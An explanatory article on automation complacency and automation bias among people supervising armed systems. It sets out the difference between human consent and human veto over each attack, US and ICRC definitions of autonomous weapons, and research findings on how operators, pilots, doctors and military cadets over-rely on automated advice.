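# Automation complacency and the shift from supervised to autonomous weapons

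## What do supervised and autonomous mean for an armed system?

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The two are related wherever an armed force relies on a person to catch a machine's mistakes before they kill someone.

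Armed forces have long relied on people in this way. Automatic air defences respond to incoming missiles faster than a human crew can. By 2022 they had been in service for over 20 years, and the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's briefing for British legislators, *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), cites an estimate that 89 countries use them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that militaries are now putting artificial intelligence into targeting, developing swarms, and widening the range of targets. Some of the newer weapons attack rather than defend, such as loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target to dive on.

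Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. It therefore helps to start with the attack itself before turning to the labels.

### The functions of an attack

An attack is a series of tasks. A person or machine has to detect an object, identify it, choose it as a target, approve the attack, guide the weapon, strike, and assess the result.

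The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reported that Israel uses fixed uncrewed guns on its borders, that South Korea has tried them, and that they can aim and fire automatically at approaching people or vehicles. Suppose a machine gun of this kind guards the fence of an ammunition depot from a tower, with a radar and a camera beside it and an operator in a room a kilometre away. At two in the morning somebody walks towards the fence. The radar detects movement. Image software identifies a person with a rifle. A ranking rule chooses that person over a second figure further off. The operator approves, motors aim the gun, it fires, and the camera shows whether the person is still moving.

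Engineers can automate any one of these functions and leave the rest to people. A motion alarm automates detection alone. The Ghost, a miniature surveillance helicopter that British forces were trialling in 2022, flies by itself and uses image analysis to identify and track targets, but a person has to do the shooting. A homing missile automates guidance. A decision-support system, which is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to accept or reject, automates much of identifying and choosing.

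Automating approval differs from automating the other steps. Software that takes over detection still detects, but when software takes over approval, nobody judges the particular attack, and a rule that somebody set earlier replaces that judgement. The ICRC notes that some proponents describe the weapon as making a "decision", but says that a human always makes the decision to launch it and to carry out the attack. On that view, automating approval moves the human decision earlier, when the person knows less about who will be at the fence.

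### Consent, veto and no supervision

Under consent, the system attacks only after a person approves that attack. Specialists call this a human in the loop. The software draws a box around the figure, labels it and aims the gun at it. The operator then decides whether to fire, using the camera picture, the label and whatever she has learned from elsewhere, such as when a patrol is due back. She can zoom in, telephone the guardhouse or refuse. If she does nothing, the gun does not fire.

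Under veto, also called having a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself unless the person watching stops it. A ten-second countdown appears beside the box, and the gun fires when it ends unless the operator presses stop. She has the same picture and the same label, but only ten seconds to use them, and the call to the guardhouse probably takes longer.

Without supervision, the operator knows only what she knew when she switched the gun on: the sector it covers, the kind of object the software will treat as a target, and the patrol timetable as it stood that evening. She may be able to shut the gun down for the rest of the night once she hears about the shooting, but she cannot prevent the shot at this figure. The human is now out of the loop, because nobody can approve or stop the individual attack.

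Switching the gun from consent to veto requires no new hardware, but it changes who may be harmed when the operator's attention fails. If she dozes off when the gun needs her consent to fire, an attacker may get through the fence. Under veto, the gun may shoot the returning patrol while she sleeps. A broken radio link has the same effect as sleep, unless the designers made the gun hold its fire whenever the link drops. Without that safeguard, a gun under veto can keep firing with nobody in charge of individual shots until the link is restored.

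Consent has a weakness too, because a button press does little to show that the operator considered the decision. If an alert arrives every few seconds and she approves every one, she is still formally in the loop. Nominal approval is a required human approval given without the time, information or attention needed to detect an error.

Official statements often don't specify what the person does, which makes phrases like "in the loop" uninformative. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revised US targeting doctrine. According to the doctrine, humans are currently in the loop and initiate actions, while in future systems AI would initiate them "with human monitoring". That is a move from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational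 decisions", but that statement doesn't specify whether every strike counts as one.

### Scales of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a ten-level scale of how a person and a computer can divide control. In the wording that later became standard, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single recommendation at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, at level 9 only if its program calls for it, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

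Consent and veto are therefore one step apart on the scale. Most of the levels above them concern what people find out afterwards.

A single number for a whole machine hides a lot, however. The depot gun scans the ground with no help from anyone and yet cannot fire without permission, so is it highly automated or not? Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens dealt with this in 2000, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They divided a task into four stages and let each stage have its own level:

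- information acquisition, which for the gun means detecting movement;
- information analysis, which means identifying the figure;
- decision and action selection, which covers choosing the target and approving the attack;
- action implementation, which covers aiming and firing.

Assessment after the shot provides new information, and the cycle starts again. When a person must consent to each shot, the depot gun's acquisition, analysis and implementation stages are highly automated, and its decision stage is moderately automated. Changing the decision stage alone is enough to remove all supervision. A weapon can therefore look almost complete as an autonomous weapon while a person still approves every shot.

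### Where policy and law draw the line

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 text used "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped "human". The change seems to make little difference, since the glossary defines an operator as a person.

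The department classes operator-supervised weapons as autonomous weapons that let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. It classes semi-autonomous weapons separately, because they are meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track potential targets, cue them to the operator, time the shot and home in on the target. A weapon can therefore count as semi-autonomous even if the operator only accepts a target that the software has marked with a box on a screen.

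The ICRC uses nearly the same core definition and also describes the mechanism. After a person activates the weapon, sensor readings such as heat, shape, movement or a radar signal trigger the force. The weapon matches these readings to a generalised "target profile", for example the infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. As ICRC (2026) states in a later position paper, the user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where. None of this requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts a landmine as an unsophisticated autonomous weapon, whereas the US directive does not apply to mines. The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target that somebody has already defined, and its 2025 paper sets decision-support systems aside.

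The two bodies agree that a weapon can be both autonomous and supervised. According to the ICRC, human operators watch almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. A weapon is supervised if a person must approve each attack or can stop it, so it is worth asking which of the two is meant. The depot gun can be classified as follows.

| Mode of the gun | Human's place | Sheridan and Verplank level | US Department of Defense category | ICRC definition |
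|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | In the loop | 5 | Semi-autonomous | Not an autonomous weapon |
| Veto | On the loop | 6 | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous weapon |
| No supervision | Out of the loop | 7 to 10 | Autonomous | Autonomous weapon |

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and determines when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, alongside the drone that delivers the explosive. The proposal matters now because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive. The argument is strong where an operator merely confirms the target a program has picked, because the errors that matter then arise in the program. But if the definition also included software that only ranks targets, it would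 no longer separate weapons that need a person's decision to strike from weapons that do not.

### One airframe, several categories

These categories describe ways of using a weapon, and one machine may allow several. For example, a pilot can fly a small drone with a camera, a processor and an explosive charge into a truck by video. With different software, the pilot marks the truck and the drone steers itself through the final few hundred metres, even if the video fails. This is called last-mile autonomy. The directive treats such a drone as semi-autonomous, and it falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. If the crew instead sends the same drone to a square on the map with instructions to attack any vehicle that matches a tank's profile, it is an autonomous weapon under both definitions.

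Whether a drone counts as semi-autonomous can depend as much on the crew's order as on the software. The US Department of Defense considers a particular formation of enemy tanks a specific target group, but not a model of tank. The drone therefore remains semi-autonomous if the crew orders it to attack "those four tanks by the bridge", but not if they order it to attack "tanks of that model, anywhere in the valley".

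The distinction can be a fine one for homing missiles. Some lock on only after launch, when the seeker in the nose switches on and searches the patch of ground in front of it. Under the American directive, these are semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures maximise the chance that only the selected targets will be in that patch. The missile behaves identically whether or not the crew got this right, so the category rests on an assumption that fails if, for example, the tanks have driven off and a bus has taken their place. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology describes Britain's Dual Mode Brimstone missile as able to search a pre-programmed area and to identify, track and strike vehicles there. It could plausibly count as either semi-autonomous or autonomous under the directive, depending on what its crew knew about the vehicles in the area.

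After a strike, outsiders therefore have trouble telling what happened. Wreckage shows what a weapon could do, but rarely which mode it was in. The same British briefing cites this uncertainty as one reason reports of autonomous weapons being used are so contested.

### Terms for the operator's errors

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, and so neglecting other evidence. The depot operator shows this bias if the screen reads "armed intruder", someone in the guardhouse radios that a farmer is out looking for a goat, and she trusts the screen.

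How much an operator should trust the software's output depends on the setting as well as on the software. Suppose that 1,000 people approach the fence in a year, that 10 of them are attackers, and that the software labels 95% of attackers and 95% of harmless people correctly. On average, it will flag 9.5 attackers (0.95 × 10) and 49.5 harmless people (0.05 × 990), so only about one alert in six will be real. An operator would be badly wrong to infer from the software's 95% accuracy that each alert is 95% likely to be real.

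Automation complacency affects how closely an operator monitors a system, rather than how the operator weighs its output. For example, after three months in which the software has missed nobody, an operator stops looking at the camera feed between alerts, even though the software has never been used in fog.

The resulting mistakes are of two kinds. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a man crawls to the fence in the fog, plainly visible on the monitor, and the operator does nothing because no box has appeared around him. In an error of commission, the operator acts on the machine's wrong advice, for example by firing when a box appears around a returning sentry.

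These two terms suit a machine that gives advice better than they suit the veto arrangement. Under a veto, the software may alert the operator to its own mistaken attack, and she can let the sentry die by doing nothing. The catch rate, which is the share of a machine's errors that its human supervisor detects and stops, is a simpler measure that covers both veto and consent.

People also sometimes trust machines too little. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is correct or more reliable than one's own judgement. Suppose the software mistakes a deer for a man in the operator's first week, and she dismisses its alerts from then on. A month later, she dismisses an alert for a real raiding party, and the guards in the depot suffer casualties.

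## What happens to people who watch over reliable machines?

Psychologists and engineers have studied lapses like the depot operator's for more than forty years, mostly in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals. Much of this research goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which pointed out that designers who try to remove the operator still leave the operator every task they don't know how to automate. What remains is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

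### What the operator loses

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, which software runs in normal conditions and a person takes over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator who controls a plant by hand can move its output to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills decay without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching the software may perform like a novice when he has to take over. If the plant's output then starts to swing, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he is mishandling it. He also takes over when the job needs more skill than usual.

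Operators' knowledge fades too, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge thought classroom teaching without practice was a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

The operator also knows less about what the process is currently doing. Later researchers call this a loss of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to intervene within seconds doesn't have time to do that.

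Bainbridge thought people could not monitor the machine effectively, even though this sounds easier than taking over from it. Citing Norman Mackworth's studies of vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Alarms can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. If software weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. And if the designers brought in the software because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear what basis the person has for judging its decisions. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

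*Ironies of Automation* supports its argument with examples rather than a test. In one example, operators resisted automation. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

Some evidence of lost skill has since come from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Still, the drop appeared within months of the software's introduction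 and is the effect that Bainbridge predicted.

### Two laboratory experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people monitor automation less well when its reliability is constant. Over two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. In the main condition, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed at either 87.5% or about 56% for some participants, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

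After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people whose routine's reliability kept changing. Overall, the first group caught about a third of the failures and the second about four-fifths. Some people in the first group had a routine that missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so how well people monitor a routine seems to depend on its predictability as well as its quality.

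When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. They missed failures when other work competed for their attention, so boredom alone can't explain the result. The finding also fits poorly with Bainbridge's half-hour limit, although malfunctions were far more frequent in the simulation than in a real cockpit.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none, whereas the previous experiment compared different kinds of automation. Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, *Automation*, describes the procedure. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Each session contained 100 events that called for a button press. Half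 the students had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond, but it stayed silent at six events and gave wrong instructions at six others. The students knew that the aid could err and that the gauges and map never did.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), an error of omission, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also made errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions even though the gauges or map in front of them contradicted each one. Almost a quarter of the aided students followed all six.

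Yet the aid helped overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. Skitka and colleagues wrote in the published paper's abstract that people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the events the aid got wrong but not of the total.

Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Skitka's averages imply that aided students got about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events right, and about 6 fewer of the 12 events on which the aid failed. If a mistake when the aid fails does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event, the students were better off without the aid. The 1.8 figure is rough, partly because any button press, right or wrong, counted as noticing a silent event.

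### Parasuraman and Manzey's model

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed two decades of such experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They argued that automation complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both.

1. A person has some tendency to check a particular machine too little. Its strength depends on the machine, including how much it automates and how consistently it works, and on the person, including her attitude to technology and her confidence in her own ability.
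2. Circumstances turn the tendency into behaviour. When several jobs compete, she takes attention away from the machine and gives it to the others.
3. She then looks at less of the raw evidence, looks at it without taking it in, or gives it too little weight beside the machine's output. Her situation awareness may suffer.
4. If the machine is right, no harm follows. She has saved effort and has learned that checking was unnecessary, so the tendency in step 1 grows. Some psychologists call this learned carelessness.
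5. If the machine is wrong, she may make an error of omission or commission. If she finds out, her trust drops, then slowly recovers.

With a reliable machine, nearly every case ends at step 4, so the tendency has a long time to grow between failures. The organisation sees nothing wrong, because a supervisor who has stopped checking gets the same results as one who checks everything. Until the machine makes a mistake, the organisation could detect the difference only by measuring her behaviour, such as where she looks or which evidence she opens.

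Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency arises mainly under multiple-task load, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone doesn't remove it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which seems slightly too strong. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka explained errors of omission and commission to one group and taught them how to avoid both. That group followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. Neither ordering students to verify every instruction, nor printing "Verify" beside each one, nor adding a second crew member made a statistically reliable difference.

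None of these measures reduced errors of omission. A plausible reason is that a trained person can check a wrong instruction but has no cue to check anything when the machine gives no instruction.

### Misplaced trust or scarce attention

A person can miss a machine's failure without having trusted the machine too much. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that someone watching several machines should check the most reliable one least often, and that even the best schedule of checks will miss some failures. To demonstrate complacency, a researcher has to show that the person checked less often than that schedule required.

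Suppose a check takes 30 seconds and always reveals an error if there is one. If 5% of a machine's recommendations are wrong, a supervisor finds one error for every 10 minutes of checking. If 0.5% are wrong, she needs 100 minutes to find one. Stopping an attack on the wrong building would justify 100 minutes of checking, though catching a misspelt word would not. Her employer would still have to give her that time.

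Skitka's first experiment gives some evidence on which explanation is right. The aided students underestimated their aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. They also tracked the moving target no better than the unaided students, so they did not put the attention they saved to measurable use. Overconfidence in the machine and clever budgeting of attention do not explain these two results well. The students probably followed the aid because it took less effort than reading the gauges. Their beliefs still played some part, because students who thought the aid improved their accuracy, or took over responsibility for the task, made more errors of both kinds.

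In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish a weak and a strong form of the bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without consulting readily available evidence. In the strong form, the person follows the machine despite knowing of contrary evidence. They regard the weak form as close to complacency and plausibly negligent, and the strong form as an unwarranted transfer of trust.

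The distinction is useful, but an experimenter who records only the final button press cannot tell the two apart. Even an eye-tracker can't reliably separate them, because people sometimes look at a contradictory reading without registering it.

Jovchevski and colleagues also do not attribute an operator's errors to automation bias if her workload is so unreasonable that she has no time to verify anything. Her approval is then nominal, in the sense used earlier. A psychologist who counts only errors would get the same figure for her as for a careless operator with ample time, but the remedy in her case would be to change the workload.

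### From students to professionals

Undergraduates in a laboratory might be more careless than professionals because they have little at stake and little experience. Those in Skitka's study had only two five-minute practice runs. But laboratory machines fail often and sessions are short, so students might instead be more alert than a professional in the sixth hour of a shift in which nothing has failed.

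Tests of professionals have mostly found the same errors. Jovchevski and colleagues recount a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the healthy engine during an engine fire. Three-quarters of those pilots shut it down, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. In 2005 Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft, then made it miss one near the end of the simulation. Considerably fewer controllers spotted that conflict than when they worked without the aid.

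Experience does not reliably protect people from complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey cite a study in which pilots with about 440 flying hours caught more automation failures than non-pilots, though both groups showed complacency. Other researchers found experienced pilots more prone to errors of omission than less experienced ones.

People make similar errors with newer machine-learning software. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced group classified about 80% correctly and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to about 20% and 46%. Experience helped considerably, but the most experienced group's accuracy still fell by about 36 percentage points.

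In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases each, along with diagnostic advice from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against about 85% for the others. All 44 had taken a course on using AI that included evaluating its output critically. The trial was small and used written cases rather than real patients.

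The medical results also complicate the 1993 finding that people monitor well when they have nothing else to do. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, note that automation bias also appears in single tasks such as looking for cancer in scans or interpreting heart traces. The results may differ because some automation is harder to check. A person in the flight simulation could check the routine by looking at a display, but a radiologist has to read the whole image to check a suggestion, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

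Findings from everyday use are less consistent. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) meta-analyzed studies of drivers supervising partly automated cars because earlier results conflicted. Some researchers had found that automation pushed drivers' mental workload to an unsuitable level, while others had found it similar to that of manual driving. Researchers also disagreed on how often drivers looked away from the road.

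Jovchevski and colleagues point out that only one of the studies they examined that explain automation bias by excessive trust mentions the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion. Algorithm aversion has a separate literature, and a designer who read only one of the two literatures would get a lopsided idea of what supervisors do. Together, they support the claim that people often misjudge when to rely on a machine, and that over-reliance is common and hard to remove, but not that people always rely too much.

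### More automation and rarer errors

The type of help a machine gives also affects its supervisor. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments on the effects of increasing automation. Under the four stages described earlier, automation is higher if it covers later stages or does more within a stage. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness got worse, and so did performance when the automation failed.

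The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. The depot gun's software would make that move if it recommended shooting at a figure instead of only drawing a box around it. The operator can then skip working out what the evidence means, and if she does, she is poorly prepared to object.

Eighteen experiments are limited evidence for a general law. Some researchers who study full-scale industrial control rooms doubt that results from simple tasks predict performance in complex plants, whose behaviour they consider hard to predict at all.

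Better machines create another problem by making errors rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. No machine gave them advice, so trust in automation played no part. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner, and they become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

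The effect extends to professionals at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast X-rays showing cancer and 50 without it to a hospital's normal workload, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a session where half showed cancer. A supervisor who intends to check everything may therefore still catch a smaller share of errors as the machine improves and errors become rarer.

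### How many errors get through

Whether a better machine makes the team safer depends on how far the supervisor's catch rate falls. If a machine makes *N* recommendations with an error rate of *p*, and the supervisor's catch rate is *c*, then the number of errors that pass is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *c*).

The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the formula, with *N* set at 1,000.

| Machine and supervisor | Error rate | Errors made | Catch rate | Errors that pass |
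|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine, watched closely | 1% | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Better machine, watched less well | 0.5% | 5 | 40% | 3 |
| Better machine, break-even | 0.5% | 5 | 60% | 2 |
| Much better machine, no supervision | 0.2% | 2 | 0% | 2 |

In the second row, the machine makes half as many errors, but the team lets more of them through because the supervisor's miss rate has tripled, from 20% to 60%. A better machine makes the team safer as long as the miss rate grows by a smaller factor than the error rate shrinks. If the error rate halves, the miss rate can double, so the catch rate can fall from 80% to 60% before the gain disappears. If the error rate drops below 0.2%, the machine alone makes fewer errors than the original team let through.

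The search experiments offer a rough check on how likely such a reversal is. When Wolfe and his colleagues cut the share of images containing a tool from 10% to 1%, the miss rate almost doubled, but the number of missed tools per 1,000 images fell from 16 to 3. Rarity alone did not come close to cancelling the benefit of having fewer targets to miss. A team would probably end up in the second row of the table only if its supervisor had also stopped looking or lost the skill to recognise an error. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot if engineers have already fixed the obvious ones.

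A faster machine can produce more undetected errors even if its supervisor stays just as alert. If the machine gets 0.5% of its recommendations wrong and the supervisor catches 80% of those errors, only 1 error passes in 1,000 recommendations. If the organisation uses the extra speed to process 3,000, 3 errors pass, one more than with the original machine.

The formula also leaves out correct recommendations that the supervisor rejects. Suppose the machine is wrong 1% of the time and she catches 80% of its errors, but she also rejects 2% of its correct recommendations. In 1,000 cases she stops 8 errors and throws out about 20 good recommendations. If accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a correct one did equal harm, the machine would do better alone, and she would improve on it only if she rejected fewer than about 0.8% of its correct recommendations. In an armed force the harms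 are seldom equal. An air-defence crew may lose its own ship if it rejects a correct warning, or shoot down an airliner if it accepts a false one.

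## Do soldiers over-trust software that identifies targets?

The pilots, doctors and students in these experiments often followed an automated aid when it was wrong, but none of them was choosing what to attack. Researchers have studied targeting software less, and most participants in those studies were civilians.

### Redirecting Tomahawk missiles

In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight. The Navy expected to launch as many as 128 of them in one strike. If an enemy missile launcher revealed its position by transmitting, the controller would have to choose which Tomahawk to redirect at it. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain examined how much of that choice to automate.

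Software was well suited to listing the missiles that had enough fuel and the right warhead, since that is a tedious search governed by fixed rules. Choosing the best missile on the list was harder to automate, because the controller might have information that the software lacked. For example, an intelligence agency might expect a second launcher to appear soon, which would be a reason to hold a particular missile back.

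In a test of this, 64 engineering undergraduates received about an hour and a half of training and two retargeting problems on paper. Each problem had a table of missiles and targets, with the time left to redirect each suitable missile. In one problem, the table also had shaded circles that ranked the suitable missiles, as a decision-support system would. For half the students, that problem included intelligence that the ranking didn't account for and that made its top choice wrong.

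Students decided faster with the ranking, whether it was right or wrong, but it made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. They gave more wrong answers when the ranking was wrong than when it was right. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in forty if the quality of the advice made no difference. Some of the gap may be because students with the wrong ranking had a harder problem, since they also had to take account of the extra intelligence. Long habit can't explain the gap, because nobody had used the aid for more than a couple of hours.

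Cummings and Guerlain dropped the ranking from their next prototype, which listed the suitable missiles and left the choice to the controller. Their decision fits a later finding by Onnasch and colleagues that automation does the most harm when it moves from analysing information to selecting an action.

A controller in a real strike would also be short of time. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues expected people planning Tomahawk strikes to rely more on automation when rushed. Participants used it significantly more often under time pressure, but the study found no significant change in how they solved the problem. Using software more therefore doesn't always mean that the user has stopped thinking.

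### A survey experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested far more people on a simpler task. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China, Japan and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aeroplane and used a short guide to its features to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

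Participants began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each whether they were right. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds to answer, and part of the aeroplane was hidden. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers varied three things at random: whether the adviser was supposedly an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it, and whether its advice was right.

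Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to overrate it, and people who knew a lot to use it sensibly. They compared this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their grasp of a subject. The results roughly fit this pattern. Their statistical model estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. For familiarity with AI alone, measured by things like whether people had read or heard about it, the figures were 19%, 29% and 22%.

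However, these figures count every change of answer, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one, which are good uses of the software. The curve therefore shows who relies on AI more, not who relies on it too much. Its upper end is also uncertain because few participants knew much about AI. Only 25 of about 9,000 answered both of the survey's quiz questions on the subject correctly.

Another difficulty is that the participants were bad at identifying the aeroplanes. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. A person who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice, especially from software that has supposedly passed extensive tests, so it is hard to call taking it bias.

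Horowitz and Kahn defended studying the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel would identify aircraft in practice, and that there was no reason to expect them to perform differently from anyone else. Their later work with cadets gives a reason to doubt the second claim.

### The West Point study

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

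The researchers had two opposite predictions. Cadets might over-trust software because armies value fast decisions and few officers understand how AI works. Or they might be more careful, because West Point teaches them about military technology and they can expect to use it when lives are at stake.

In the practice rounds, the cadets correctly identified 77% of the aeroplanes and the civilians 52%. The main analysis covered only cases where the adviser was supposedly an AI, in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aeroplane to identify it.

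| Result | Cadets | Civilians | Share of which rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice, raw count | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, adjusted prediction | 8.3% | 18.2% | Only easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, raw count | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |

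The first two rows describe the same behaviour, but one counts every round and the other counts only the rounds where the advice was wrong. Nobody can follow wrong advice when the advice is right, so counting every round makes the errors look rarer. The advice was wrong in roughly half the rounds, so excluding the others roughly doubles the percentages.

The adjusted predictions come from a statistical model that used 870 rounds from both groups and controlled for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes to AI. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians. In both the raw and adjusted figures, cadets made errors of commission about half as often as civilians, although the raw figure for cadets is based on only 20 errors.

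The study counts only participants who switched their answer after wrong advice. It leaves out those who had already made the same mistake as the AI and kept their answer, so the cadets' 8.3% switching rate doesn't mean that they caught the other 91.7% of the AI's errors. If first answers in these rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets would have caught the error, finishing with the right answer, in about 69% of rounds with wrong advice (77% minus 8.3%), and civilians in about 34% (52% minus 18.2%).

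By this estimate, 25 points of the 35-point gap come from the cadets' greater skill at recognising aircraft and 10 from their greater resistance to bad advice. The estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit and nothing was hidden in them. Armed forces that want people to catch software's mistakes may gain more from teaching them to do the task themselves than from warning them about automation bias.

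Cadets also responded more than civilians did to how the researchers described the adviser. Counting AI and human advisers together, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. The paper's summary statistics give higher overall rates of switching, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages.

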